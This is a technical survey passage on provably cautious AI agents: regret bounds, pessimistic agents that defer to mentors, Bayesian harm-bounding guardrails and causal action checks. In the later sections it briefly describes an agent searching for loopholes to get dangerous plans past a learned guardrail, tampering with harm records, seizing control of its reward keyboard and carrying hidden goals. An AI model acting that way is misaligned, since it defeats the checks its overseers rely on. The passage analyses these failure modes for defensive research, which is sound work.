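If the loss in a single round can be large, an agent can have low regret and still cause a disaster. A regret bound of √T is 1,000 after a million rounds. An agent that otherwise chooses perfectly could cause one catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 and stay within this bound, and the catastrophe would add only 0.001 to its average loss per round. After a hundred million rounds, the bound is 10,000, which allows ten such catastrophes in total.

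Many of these algorithms also favour uncertain options. Contrary to the pessimism principle, OFUL and LinUCB choose the option with the highest plausible value, so that they don't overlook a good one. Kosoy's algorithm is similarly optimistic. It picks the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data, then makes the max-min choice under that hypothesis.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple infra-Bayesian agent on a problem with a trap. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. The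 Bayesian agents in the table assume a probability and maximize expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right probability and far better than one with the wrong probability. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution increased its regret. Choosing the worse option in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such rounds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds grow in proportion to T.

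The infra-Bayesian agent's caution didn't remove the danger of learning by trial. Its median regret in risky worlds was 9.6, which is the expected loss from choosing the trapped option once. The median run therefore included one such choice, because the agent had to find out which option gave more reward.

In this experiment the agent carries on after a catastrophe. If a mistake is permanent, low regret may be impossible. Suppose an agent must go through one of two identical doors and can't go back. Every later round is worth 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T later rounds is pT if the left door is the bad one and (1 − p)T if the right door is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

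Appel and Kosoy avoid the problem for reinforcement learning by dividing time into episodes that start afresh, which assumes that the effects of every mistake end with the episode. The argument about the doors also fails if the agent can learn which door is safe without opening it, for example by asking someone who knows.

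## Acting cautiously on several hypotheses and asking for help

An agent that can ask for help has a way to solve the two-door problem. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent can hand a decision to an adviser instead of finding out by trial which choices are traps. The paper proves a regret bound for this setting if the real environment is one of a finite list of candidates.

Other methods allow infinitely many hypotheses. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and guards against bad outcomes under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Hypotheses can disagree about values as well as facts, because each one also predicts rewards or harm.

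Suppose an agent is considering a new plan and has three hypotheses. They started with equal weights, and the data have since shifted them (all the numbers are invented):

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Value of the new plan | Chance that it causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| C | 2% | 0.2 | 30% |

A familiar plan is harmless and worth 0.5 under all three hypotheses. The new plan has an average value of 0.78 and an average chance of harm of 0.73%, so an agent that averages will choose it, even if its designers forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. Under the worst hypothesis, the chance of harm is 30%, so a rule based on that hypothesis blocks the plan. This prevents a serious risk if C is true, but if A is true, the agent loses 0.3 in value for almost no gain in safety.

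### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that applies such a rule throughout its life. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict the next observation and reward from the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that sets how pessimistic it is.
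2. It makes the max-min choice of policy over these models. That policy's worst expected return is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights, draws a model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way, and calculates what that behaviour would earn in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

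With β = 0.95, the agent in the example keeps only hypotheses A and B and picks the new plan, whose worst value is then 0.7. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three hypotheses and prefers the familiar plan. Suppose it then draws hypothesis A and a mentor who would follow the new plan. The mentor's plan looks better by 0.3, so if the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of asking for help.

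Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected return of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the hypotheses. The result doesn't establish how long this takes.

The comparison also restarts at each step, so an agent that has gone through the bad door still meets the standard. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize such guarantees for this reason. A separate theorem covers keeping the agent out of traps.

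### Events that have never happened

That theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise quickly enough from the history of actions and observations. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might be. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The argument has four steps:

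- Until E happens, the true world and the copy make the same predictions, so the data can't change the ratio of their weights.
- The true world's weight is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
- If the copy's weight is above 1 − β, it must be among the models that the agent keeps, because the other models' weights add up to less than β.
- Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent picks something else or, if every option has a value of zero, lets the mentor decide.

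The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is therefore at most

(1 − β) / (starting weight of the copy).

If the true world starts with a weight of 0.001 and the copy with a hundredth of that, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over. The copy gains weight too but stays at a hundredth of the true world's. If the true world's weight reaches 0.5, β = 0.99995 is enough.

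This weakens their informal case that the agent would be useful. They argue that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that are 99% certain to be real. But fewer patterns are 99.995% certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 would have no guarantee in this example.

The agent can outperform its mentor in at least one simple case. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

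### Making novelty look dangerous

An agent that averages over its hypotheses can be just as cautious if it believes that something terrible is possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L. In familiar situations, experience makes such losses seem unlikely. After a new kind of event, the agent has less relevant experience, and the possible loss lowers its expected value. A mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or less.

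If the chance of getting −L forever is p, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so p = 2/(L + 1) is enough to bring in the mentor. In the three-hypothesis example, if harm means getting −L forever, averaging lowers the new plan's value to −1 or below once L reaches 273.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the weight of the true world. But each extra bit in K doubles the required L. If L is 1,000 times the required value, the agent's own policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E.

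They also prove that, over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). To achieve this, the agent lets mentors act for stretches that start at random times and become rarer but longer. With the schedule in the theorem and γ = 0.99, mentors still act about a quarter of the time after a billion steps and about 4% of the time after a trillion. The agent also calls on mentors when its expected value is too low. If L = 1,000 and the true world takes 100 bits to describe, the expected number of such steps is at most about 7 million.

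Neither design distinguishes good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may be unable to reach outcomes that take more skill than any mentor has. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor may be unable to stop it.

### Bounding the chance of harm from one action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a guardrail, separate from the agent, that estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if this limit is too high. They compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The highest risk that any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk, whereas a majority vote can be wrong.

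Their first version assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product. Write w and h for the weight and predicted harm of the true hypothesis, and w′ and h′ for those of the hypothesis that the guardrail selects. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest weight, and then

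w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h.

Dividing by w shows that h′ is at least h, so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the risk. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Before that point, the rule can be less cautious than averaging. In the example, it selects C and reports a 30% risk. But if hypothesis A predicted a 0.9% chance of harm instead of 0.1%, the rule would select A and allow the plan under a 1% limit, even though the average risk would be 1.45%.

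An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees. The second version therefore relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Dividing the largest product by this lower limit gives a valid but loose bound.

A tighter bound adapts a result from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gave the first finite error bounds for an agent in a general environment. The guardrail goes through the hypotheses from highest weight to lowest. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight up to and including that hypothesis, and reports the highest risk any kept hypothesis assigns. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported risk is never too low, at any time or for any action.

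With prior weights of one third, the rules give these results for the new plan:

| Rule | Reported risk | Decision with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73% | Allow |
| Independent data | 30% | Block |
| Dependent data, loose bound, δ = 0.05 | 36% | Block |
| Dependent data, α = 0.01 | 30% | Block |
| Dependent data, α = 0.05 | 0.5% | Allow |

With α = 0.01, the guarantee holds with 95% probability. With α = 0.05, it holds with only about 85% probability, and the guardrail ignores C.

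If A is true, the 30% estimate is 300 times too high. Bengio and colleagues have not found a limit on how much their bound can overestimate risk, and they list this as an open problem. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict that some untried, harmless action is dangerous.

They tested the guardrails on a game with ten options. Each option has ten features that are either on or off, and its average reward is the number of active features that also appear on a hidden list. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Otherwise it lasts up to 25 steps. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. Over 10,000 games, the results were:

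- With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it usually reported too low a risk.
- With intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.
- The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the other rule with a low α, although its assumptions were false in this game.

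A 95% guarantee here requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail blocks nearly everything when α is that small. The game is small and artificial, but its results are no evidence that the theorem's setting is practical.

The risk allowed for each action also accumulates over many actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%. With a limit of 1% per action, the chance can still reach about 22%.

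### Acting and causing harm

Two later papers apply a similar rule to causal graphs, which show what affects what. *CIVeX* (2026) checks actions that language-model agents propose, such as restarting a service or changing a database. It allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its benefit is at least zero under every candidate graph. If the true graph is among the candidates, the probability of acting and causing harm is at most the error rate of a single estimate, however many graphs there are. If approval under any one graph were enough, each estimate would need a lower error rate. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) proves that when the benefits under each graph are known, such a rule can fail only if the true graph is no longer among the candidates.

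Both papers point out that they bound the chance that the agent both acts and causes harm. The chance of harm given that it acts can be much higher. If a system approves 1% of proposals and the bound is also 1%, every action it takes could be harmful without violating the bound. This matters most for very cautious systems, which act on few proposals.

### If the truth is missing

All these guarantees except Ebtekar and Cohen's safety bound require the true hypothesis to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that observes a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, such as a 60% and a 40% chance of heads. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent favours one hypothesis by odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one. Later it becomes just as certain of the other, and it keeps switching forever. Taking the worst case doesn't help if both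 hypotheses wrongly predict that an action is safe.

A richer list of hypotheses makes this less likely. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows a list that includes every world a program can simulate. But Aryal and colleagues argue that when an agent is part of the world it models, no feasible list can contain the exact environment. One response is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and Bengio and colleagues also call for bounds that work with partial explanations.

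The true hypothesis needs a reasonable prior weight as well as a place on the list. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so designers have to assume a lower limit on that weight. If a hypothesis's prior weight halves with every bit in its description, one that takes 100 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. A 95% guarantee then requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so the guardrail has to account for almost any hypothesis that predicts harm and that the data haven't ruled out.

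### How good the mentor must be

The agent depends on its mentor being unlikely to carry out a dangerous plan, which is a weaker requirement than recognising every such plan. Cohen and Hutter note that people might fail to spot a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to carry it out themselves. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the adviser in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* doesn't even have to perform well, as long as it takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

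Even a careful mentor may fail after taking over from someone else. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the consequences of earlier actions by other policies. For example, a good driver who takes the wheel during a skid may have no safe option left.

The mentor must also be available often enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one and similar situations call for similar actions.

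For example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and a wrong action has on average a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that has asked about only a few kinds has to guess in the rest, and half its guesses are wrong. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 270,000.

Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent then asks for help at random times and whenever its situation is too different from earlier ones in which the mentor took the action it now intends. As the number of steps T grows, the rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero. The agent doesn't need to assign weights to world-models, but convergence can be very slow. With ten features, the number of requests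 grows like T^(41/42), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 600 million requests in a billion steps.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap, the comparison counts all the reward it loses as a result.

### Finding the worst hypothesis

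A computer can check all of 1,024 hypotheses, but exact calculation is infeasible when the hypotheses include every possible program. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models, and no program can compute Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the hypotheses' weights and find cautious hypotheses, but they warn that finding the whole set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than estimating their weights.

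A learned guardrail is also a proxy. If it misses the danger in one out of every 10,000 proposed plans, an agent that submits 10,000 random plans has a 63% chance of getting a dangerous one approved. An agent that searches for loopholes would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the worry that the trained predictor might itself have hidden goals. They propose training it only to match the probabilities that a fixed prior and dataset imply, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Their theorem shows that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others.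 C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. For example, if R were 10⁻⁹ and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small but don't measure them.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety relative to the predictor's target probabilities, which may be wrong about the world. In the three-hypothesis example, a perfectly honest predictor would report a risk of 0.73% even if C were true. Its guardrail compares a plan's predicted odds of harm with the odds of harm from giving no answer, so it could allow a plan that the worst-case rule would block.

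### Saying what counts as harm

A guardrail can learn about harm only from records, and records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper compares a hypothesis about actual harm with one about recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Once the records become inaccurate, the data favour the hypothesis about recorded harm, and the guardrail may stop protecting against actual harm.

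Caution can prevent the first failure. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both hypotheses until then. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the tampering before it happens.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar reason not to seize control of its own reward. One of its models might predict reward from the number someone types at a keyboard, and another from the operators' actual satisfaction. An agent that averages over its models might try taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. If the pessimistic agent keeps both models, it values taking over the keyboard no more highly than the second model predicts.

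Even a precise definition of harm may be impossible to enforce exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules. If no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The paper adds that blocking harmless outputs can create risk, for example by withholding a safety warning that someone needs.
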